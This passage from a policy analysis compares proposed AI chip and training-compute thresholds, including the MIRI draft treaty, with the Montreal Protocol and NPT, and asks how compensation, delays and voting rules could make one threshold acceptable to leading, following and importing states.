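A threshold of 20,000 is now the importer's worst option, because it covers all of the importer's chips, 60% of the leader's and none of the follower's. A country with modern data centres would do better under a lower threshold that treated everyone's chips alike. A poorer country with a few old chips could still prefer a high threshold, mainly to avoid the cost of inspections.

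Some importing states might even support strict limits on the leading powers, as many states without nuclear weapons have done. In July 2017, 122 states, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Singapore abstained, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Countries that cannot win an arms race have reason to fear its consequences and little to lose from stopping it, and the same could be true of a race to build the most powerful AI.

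The states that voted for the nuclear ban want AI chips, though they did not want nuclear weapons of their own. Limits on American computing power could also reduce the AI services they rent and the investment they receive from American companies. India and Brazil have called for a wider distribution of AI resources, which would not require the leading states to give up any of theirs. An importing state might therefore support limits on training the most dangerous models but oppose a cap on chip production that made ordinary computing scarcer.

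The public record offers better evidence that importing states want equal treatment than of which threshold they would accept. The European Commission objected to separate treatment for some EU member states, and Malaysia refused to apply American conditions to other countries' companies. Neither objection was about whether the threshold should be 4,800 or 20,000 TPP. In treaty talks, importing states might accept a fairly low threshold if it also bound the leading states and still let importers buy chips. They might reject a higher one that let the suppliers decide whom to trust.

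## Thresholds in draft treaties on advanced AI

Governments have argued over chip thresholds only in export controls, but researchers have drafted treaties with numerical thresholds, none of which any government has adopted. One of the most detailed is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. It would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely.

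The draft's main hardware threshold applies to clusters, not single chips. Each party must declare any group of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 253,000 TPP, and let inspectors monitor how the chips are used.

### How training limits lead to 16 H100s

The draft's threshold for clusters follows from its limits on training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need no approval. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, because companies have already released the weights of many powerful models and no treaty could recall them.

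These limits are far below current practice. MIRI estimates that a training run at the upper limit would cost about a million dollars, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much computation. By late 2025 the largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the upper limit.

The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is:

time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × share of the peak achieved)

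An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and the drafters assume that a developer achieves half of that. At this rate, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold above which a run needs approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, above which runs are banned. If clusters of up to 100 H100s could go undeclared, a banned run would take less than four months.

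MIRI gives two main reasons for such low training limits. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and the amount needed for any given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 do now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

It also restricts research on better AI chips and better ways of making them. This could matter more than the threshold to a state that is behind in chips, because it would take away that state's main way of catching up. The restriction covers the design of "more performant" chips, but it is unclear from the text whether that means better than the best chips in the world or better than a country's own.

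### What counts as an AI chip

The drafters accept that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They rely mainly on the capacity of the whole cluster, and their draft would require monitoring of any cluster above the threshold whose chips could be set up to train or run AI models. They leave the definition of an AI chip to an annex that negotiators would have to write. The definition of a cluster also refers to server connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, which ordinary internet users do not have.

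The first version of the draft measures capacity only in operations per second, on the grounds that memory matters less for training. The second version adds a memory test. The choice affects chips like Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory.

A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide many of the remaining details. It would choose the monitoring methods, keep a list of permitted training techniques, test models trained under supervision and propose new thresholds when the old ones were no longer suitable.

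### Who can change the numbers

An Executive Council supervises the technical body. At first its only members are the United States and China, and either can veto a change to the thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the training limits or the cluster line at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. CoCom and Wassenaar, by contrast, could not change a list even temporarily without every member's consent.

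A veto that kept the training limit unchanged would loosen the rules as algorithms improve, because developers could legally train more capable models. A veto that kept the cluster line unchanged would tighten the rules as chips improve, because the line would cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. A Council member that wanted looser rules would therefore have reason to block a cut in the training limit, and one that wanted stricter rules would have reason to block an increase in the cluster line.

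Amendments to the treaty itself also need only the Council's consensus, and they then bind every party. The other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. They can also attend a review conference every three years, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions.

The Council must also agree to every challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the site of a suspected violation. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body learns. Other parties have no such right to the information.

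### Duties and benefits for the other parties

Every party would register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for the technical body's approval. For a training run between the two limits, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, whichever country it was in. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, subject to the Council's veto.

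An appendix sets out a slower timetable than the 120 days in the main text:

| Clusters above | Authorities find and monitor them by |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Day 10 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | Day 100 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Year 2 |

This timetable would bind the leading state first, because its companies own most of the largest data centres. But those data centres could usually stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into shared buildings and use them remotely. A university in an importing state would have more time to comply than Microsoft or Google but might face more disruption.

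In return, parties could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. For an importing state, this would be an improvement on American licensing, under which Washington can add a country to a list without explaining why. But the draft allows monitoring methods that include a remote switch, which the Council could use to disable chips if it could not verify compliance. An importing state would then depend on two foreign governments to keep using chips it had already paid for.

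States that make chipmaking equipment would do worse. Every transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between parties, would need the Council's consensus, so China could veto a Dutch sale to South Korea, and the United States could veto one to China. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, which would reduce demand for the equipment. The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act because it would let the United States overrule Dutch licensing decisions, and this draft would leave the Dutch with even less control.

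### Four proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten collect the thresholds in four proposals from 2025: the MIRI draft; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The next table uses their figures and converts the limits into H100s. Its third column gives the number of H100s that would reach the banned amount of training in one year, under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed.

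| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in a year | Training needs approval or a licence (FLOP) | Clusters monitored or licensed (H100s) | Clusters banned (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | 32 | 10²² | 16 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 320 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 10²⁵ | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 10²⁵ | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |

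Miotti's cluster limits are 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre's are 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. Koopmanschap and Barten give no bit length. The table assumes 16 bits; at 8 bits an H100 is twice as fast, so each limit would allow half as many H100s.

The largest cluster Miotti allows, at 10¹⁹ operations per second, would need more than three years at full speed to reach the compute threshold for the training ban. The largest one Aguirre allows could reach it in less than four months. Inspectors could therefore prevent most banned runs under Miotti's limits by checking cluster sizes, but under Aguirre's they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

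The proposals also bind different states first. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI ban would have covered both it and the largest American models, while Al Ramiah's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered those American models but not DeepSeek-V3. This limit resembles the threshold of 14,000 TPP in the worked example, which covered all of the leader's chips but none that the follower had designed. However, Al Ramiah's proposal also includes production caps and export controls on chipmaking equipment, so it would affect the states that make that equipment from the start.

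The other two proposals set their training ban at twice the computation of the largest runs of late 2025, so it would have bound nobody at that time. Computation for the largest models had been growing four to five times a year, and at that rate the leading developers would reach the ban in about six months. The proposals' cluster limits would constrain states earlier, starting with the leading state and importing states with very large data centres. The United States has allowed G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, and either company would exceed both limits if it put them all in one cluster. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither proposal restricts chipmaking tools, so tool-making states would have less reason to object.

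### Why slower chips offer less protection under a cluster limit

Under a per-chip threshold, a state whose chips fall just below it can build a data centre of any size without declaring it. A cluster limit removes this advantage because it counts the combined computing power of all the chips. The table shows how many chips of each type it would take to exceed 16 H100-equivalents, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

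| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 17 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 20 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 32 |
| Axelera Europa | 5,000 | 51 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 107 |

A threshold of 14,000 TPP per chip would exempt any number of 910Cs. Under the cluster line, Huawei's customers could keep 19 of them undeclared and Nvidia's could keep four B300s, which together have about the same computing power. Since AI data centres have thousands of chips, the line would cover them whichever chips they used. Designers would also gain nothing by splitting a large chip into four, because the total computing power would be the same.

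In the worked example, a threshold of 4,800 covers everyone's chips and benefits all three states when each counts shares. A low cluster line would have nearly the same effect, but it would not satisfy a leader that counts units, because the leader would still have the most chips to declare.

States with slower chips could be at a disadvantage, because their data centres use more electricity for the same work and are therefore easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. The H20 needs almost four times as much power for the same arithmetic, so an H20 data centre would reach 10 megawatts at roughly 2,600 H100-equivalents. A state with more efficient chips could hide more computing power below the detectable level.

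A high cluster limit creates a different inequality. Under Miotti's ban on clusters above about 10,000 H100s, a state could stay within the limit by spreading its chips across many medium-sized data centres, but companies that had already built very large ones would have to break them up. The states would then argue about the size of data centres instead of the speed of chips.

### The dispute over which chips count

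Even a cluster limit needs a minimum performance level for the chips it counts. If negotiators set it at 4,800 TPP, the main American threshold, H20s would not count toward the limit, however many a company owned. China would gain most, because its companies have bought most chips of this kind. The leading state would want a lower minimum, and negotiators would again have to argue over a per-chip threshold, this time to define a cluster.

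The states could also disagree about how much each chip counts. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by total processing performance (TPP), but its faster memory makes it more useful for running models than that figure suggests. A following state with many H20s would prefer to count only arithmetic, while a leading state would prefer to count memory too.

Negotiators would have a similar argument over numerical precision. Rubin's TPP of 140,000 is based on 4-bit arithmetic, while the 910C's 12,800 is based on 16-bit arithmetic. American negotiators could argue that 4-bit speed is a poor guide to training performance and ask to count every chip at 8 or 16 bits, which would reduce the declared total for American data centres. Using Nvidia's higher speed figure for running models would instead raise Rubin's count from about 9 H100-equivalents to almost 13.

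A third argument would be over which chips count as one cluster. Someone could keep 15 H100s in each of 50 offices and train a model across all of them. The MIRI draft forbids owners from splitting or rotating chips to avoid the threshold, and bans research into training methods designed for such scattered chips. These rules depend on an owner's purpose, which is harder to establish than the number of chips in a building.

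### Is the line too low?

The drafters chose 16 H100s partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. In mid-2025 that many cost about $500,000, and few individuals owned them. MIRI adds that hobbyists would not reach 10²² FLOP by accident. Both points are reasonable for private users but less reassuring for small companies and universities. As chips improve, less equipment is also needed to reach the threshold. One server with eight B300s is equivalent to 30 H100s and already exceeds it.

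One online critic calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, and suggested allowing about 64. The drafters replied that the relevant comparison was their own training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times smaller than those runs. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach that limit in six months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the training limit, and anyone who accepts a higher one can also accept a higher cluster threshold.

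Another commenter pointed out that the threshold for the training ban is also much lower than those in existing laws. The European Union applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California to those above 10²⁶. The commenter thought legislators had chosen those numbers for political reasons, and MIRI replied that its own analysis had focused on safety. The laws allow companies to train models above their thresholds, so a government could accept 10²⁵ as a trigger for reporting and still refuse a ban at 10²⁴.

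Enforcement is a stronger objection. MIRI accepts that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. The drafters would rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find such clusters, but a government hiding them could interfere with all three. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a version of the same article on a book's website, also sets the threshold at 16 and acknowledges that checking a country's own round-up of chips may not be enough if the government undermines the process. A rival might therefore trust a country's declaration of its large data centres but not of its small clusters.

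### Two powers and everyone else

An importing state could object that two governments would set the rules for all. The drafters reply that the United States and China lead in AI and would have an outsized say in any agreement. They add that their structure lets the technical body decide quickly, subject to a veto by any Council member. They leave open which other countries might join the Council and expect states to negotiate membership according to their bargaining strength. Such negotiations might bring in a military power or a country with an essential part of the supply chain, but they offer little to Indonesia or Brazil. This approach also conflicts with the call by Brazil, India and other BRICS members for the UN to have the central role.

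The drafters do not expect the two leading powers to sign soon. They write that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. They suggest starting with a joint declaration and confidential exchanges about data centres, and moving to limits later. They propose that Taiwan, whose factories the treaty would have to cover, accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

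States that did not join would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the tools to make them. They could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use, although the draft suggests the parties could end this access too. A party that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, give up or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

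The draft also allows parties to act against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but could go on to sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The drafters regard the threat of such action as essential, because a single project anywhere could endanger everyone.

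In the worked example, a state compares each threshold with having no treaty. Under the draft's penalties, once the United States and China had agreed, an importing state would instead have to compare membership with losing its chip supply, so it might sign even if it thought the threshold unfair. The United States and China would have more freedom to refuse, because the treaty could not take effect without them.

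## Treaty terms that could make one threshold acceptable to unequal states

A treaty can also reward reluctant states for signing, instead of threatening their chip supply. The parties could keep one threshold but give weaker states money, more time to comply, guaranteed access to chips or a vote on later changes. Two older treaties tried such terms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It restricts every party's own production and use, so it is closer to a coverage rule than export controls are. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to help with nuclear energy.

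### Later deadlines for weaker parties

The Montreal Protocol set the same final limit on CFCs for all countries but let developing countries reach it later. Under *Article 5*, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person could delay its duties by ten years. Richer countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The gap grew to 14 years because the richer countries later brought their own deadline forward from 2000.

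During the delay, a developing country's CFC use could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person. Its later cuts were measured against that cap or its average use in 1995–1997, whichever was lower. Those years were still ahead in 1987, so a country below the cap could get a larger allowance by using more CFCs before the cuts began. A chip treaty with a future baseline would likewise encourage a following state to fill its data centres before the baseline year.

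The Protocol treats HCFCs, an early replacement for CFCs, similarly. Developing countries must stop using them by 2030, except for a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing existing equipment. A chip treaty could include a similar allowance for replacing broken chips.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, later replacements that warm the climate. Most developing countries had to freeze their use from 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. A second group has until 2028 to freeze its use and until 2047 to cut it by 85%. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), developing countries' production and use of HFCs began falling in 2023, before the first of these limits applied, so later deadlines do not always lead countries to put off all change.

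The United States would object to a similar delay for China. China counts as a developing country under the Protocol, and a per-person limit would heavily favour it. By the estimates given at the start, the United States has about 36 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people and China about 1.2. If a treaty let China reach the American per-person level, it would own about four times as much computing power as the United States.

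A delay would also give China time to catch up. Even a two-year delay would be twice as long as the follower needs in Gan's main scenario. The parties could reduce this risk by delaying only the limits and requiring China to declare its chips from the first day, like everyone else.

### Compensation

The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries only a general promise of aid, credits and help with new technology. In London in 1990, the parties replaced this promise with a Multilateral Fund, whose rules are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). The Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Richer countries contribute in proportion to their assessed share of the UN budget, and a committee with balanced representation of both groups oversees the spending. China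 joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Fund.

The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for its first three years, between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023, and $965 million for 2024–2026. By 2025 countries had pledged $5.14 billion in total and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Developing countries had completely stopped using CFCs and, since 1991, had phased out about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-damaging chemicals, weighted by the harm each does. The Fund paid out less than $8,000 for each of those tonnes, but its account does not separate the effect of its money from that of national laws.

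Developing countries' duties depend on this money. A country can notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised funding or technology has fallen short. The other parties must then discuss the case before they can start non-compliance proceedings. This protects poorer countries from broken promises, but in a chip treaty it would worry the leading state, because a following state could complain that its payments had fallen short and exceed its limits while the parties discussed the complaint.

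Contributors may also pay less than the experts recommend. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the Protocol's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. The Secretariat called the package adequate, but many delegates thought it was less than countries needed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

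A similar fund for chips could pay for cameras and inspectors, and for moving small clusters into shared buildings. This would help importing states most. Paying a country for the computing power it gave up would cost far more. Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter, almost half of all the money pledged to the Multilateral Fund since 1991. The US Congress would be unlikely to pay China on that scale.

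Tool-making states would have a different objection. Under the Protocol's rules, richer countries pay into the Fund and cannot draw on it, so the Netherlands would have to contribute even if the treaty ended ASML's sales in China.

### Guaranteed access in return for restraint

Article IV of the NPT, in force since 1970, recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. The parties also promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. In return, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections.

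Suppliers and buyers have argued for about 50 years over whether the suppliers have kept this promise. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. From 1992 the Group required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. Suppliers argue that Article IV rights depend on a state's non-proliferation duties, so they may refuse a risky sale. Many developing countries object that the Group adds conditions the treaty does not contain.

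The Group weakened its position in 2008, when it exempted India from the inspection rule. India had never joined the NPT, so it gained access to nuclear trade without accepting the treaty's restraints. The dispute continues, and in the preparations for the 2026 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again called for the fullest possible exchange, according to a United Nations record.

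A chip treaty could guarantee that compliant parties can buy chips above the threshold or rent computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources could attract states not at the forefront of AI. Leading states might also favour it as a way to increase their share of the world market.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes two ways to share access to a model that several countries develop together. Users could reach the model online through a central operator, or the operator could send a copy to a licensed organisation in each country, which could adapt it for local use. The second option gives each country more control but creates more copies that spies could steal. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes that development banks and donors help pay for computing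 in poorer countries, with safeguards against tying users to one supplier.

*Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of AI in scientific research, finds that the communities least able to afford their own computing depend most on systems they cannot inspect or run locally. It favours regional computing centres and models with openly available weights over subsidised online access, which brings in more users but deepens this dependence.

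In a treaty, that advice would conflict with the need for supervision. Inspectors can monitor a regional data centre, but nobody can take back a model's weights once a country has copied them. The leading state would therefore prefer to offer online access, which it can cut off. Nvidia's halt to server shipments would give Indonesia and Malaysia reason to distrust such an offer. A useful guarantee would specify when a supplier may refuse and who rules on a buyer's complaint, but Article IV specifies neither.

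A guaranteed supply of American chips would probably do little to persuade China, which turned away most of the H200s it could have bought. China might value guaranteed access to chipmaking tools much more, because it could use them to make better chips of its own. The United States would object for the same reason. The Netherlands and Japan might welcome the tool sales but share some of the American security concerns.

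### Changing the number without a new treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. The current procedure is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*:

1. Expert panels review the science, the available technology and the costs.
2. The Secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the proposal, but it must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
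4. Six months after official notice, the change normally binds every party, including any that voted against it.

The same procedure applies to the weights that convert different chemicals into a common unit. A chip treaty could use this procedure for the definition of TPP as well as for the threshold.

The parties agreed on their first adjustments on 29 June 1990, which took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). By 2018 the parties had adjusted the Protocol seven times. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Almost ten years after the Kigali Amendment, 25 parties had not ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*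 (2026).

The parties adopted all these adjustments without using the voting rule. In July 2026 the Secretariat's head, Megumi Seki, warned that they might have to vote on a committee seat, and said a vote would be their first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's 40 years. The rule may still have helped, because a country that knows the others can outvote it has less reason to hold out.

Wassenaar has no such fallback, and the NPT's review conferences also work by consensus. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Its president, Do Hung Viet, proposed four versions of the final document. He said his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy", according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

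Any voting rule for a chip treaty would have to specify whose votes count. The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 rule, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. If a chip treaty counted computing power in the same way, the United States would have a veto, because all other countries together have about 28% of it.

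A chip treaty could adapt the separate majorities that replaced this rule in 1990 by requiring a majority of chip-producing states and a majority of importing states. The United States and China would both object, since the other chip producers could then outvote either of them. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by giving both countries a veto.

Another clause from the 1987 Montreal Protocol could make vetoes less damaging. It scheduled a cut in CFCs to half their 1986 level from July 1998, unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A chip treaty could also schedule future thresholds that would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop them. A state that wanted to keep the old threshold would then have to win votes instead of withholding consent.

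### Why limiting ozone-damaging chemicals was easier

Countries that gave up CFCs under the Montreal Protocol could still have refrigerators, because companies could replace the chemicals. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) notes that consumers began boycotting CFC spray cans in the 1970s, long before the treaty. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. A country that gives up computing power, however, has nothing to replace it with. Nvidia has lobbied against limits on its sales, and a chip treaty would give it no substitute to sell.

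The Montreal Protocol let developing countries use CFCs for ten extra years, which gave them no military advantage over countries that had stopped. With chips, the same delay could change which country leads in AI, so later deadlines are much riskier for the leading state than they were under the Protocol.

Scientists can also check countries' reports by measuring chemicals in the air, though the measurements do not always show which country's report is wrong. In November 2026 the parties discussed a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amounts observed in the atmosphere. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure the world's AI chips, so they would find it harder to check whether a country with a later deadline was staying within its cap.

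The Protocol's trade rules are easier to apply to chips. Starting in 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and starting in 1993, they had to ban exports to them. Parties could exempt a non-member that followed the same rules and reported its data. A chip treaty would need such an exemption for Taiwan, which probably could not become a party.

### Changing the follower's answer

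The follower in the worked example wants a threshold of 14,000, just above its own best chip, but the leader would refuse it. The next table shows average yearly scores over a ten-year treaty. A delay exempts only the follower's own chips. A payment of 58 points makes a threshold of 4,800 as good for the follower as one of 14,000, assuming that states can trade points for money.

| Terms | Leader | Follower | Importer |
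|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 throughout | −32 | 108 | 3 |
| 4,800 throughout | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4,800, with a two-year delay for the follower | 34 | 62 | 41 |
| 4,800, with a five-year delay for the follower | 9 | 79 | 27 |
| 4,800, with the leader paying the follower 58 | −8 | 108 | 50 |
| 4,800, with the leader and importer each paying 29 | 21 | 108 | 21 |

The leader still gains from the treaty if the delay lasts no more than about six years, or about five if it values each year's benefits 10% less than those of the year before. The importer also loses from the delay, because its own chips are covered from the start while most of the follower's are not. The leader cannot afford the full payment alone, but it can afford a share if the importer pays the rest.

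Extra terms matter mainly if the follower holds out for 14,000, because it would gain from signing at 4,800 even without them. In that case, even a short delay might end the standoff.

If the states count units of computing power instead of shares, the leader is the one that needs compensation, because it loses 10 points at a threshold of 4,800. The follower and the importer could together give it more than 10 points and still gain. The Gulf states similarly compensated a leading state when they promised to invest in American data centres, though they received chips in return, not a treaty.

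Guaranteed purchases or a vote on later changes would help this follower less. It already makes its own chips, so it would gain less from purchases than the importer would. A vote would help most if the follower could use it to keep raising the threshold as its chips improved, but the leader would then insist on a veto over increases.

The follower wants to keep its own chips outside the limits, and a delay comes closest to that. But the leader would need a cap on the exempt chips. In the example, the follower's own chips make up 7 of the world's 100 units of computing power, and the leader has 70. Suppose the treaty froze the leader's stock while the follower's exempt chips grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which world computing capacity grew in the year to November 2026. The exempt chips alone would overtake the leader's stock in less than two and a half years.

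A cap of 7 units would prevent this, but a follower like China, which seems to care most about the chips it expects to make, would gain little from such a delay. To change the follower's answer, the leader would have to let the exempt stock grow by an agreed amount and give up part of its lead.
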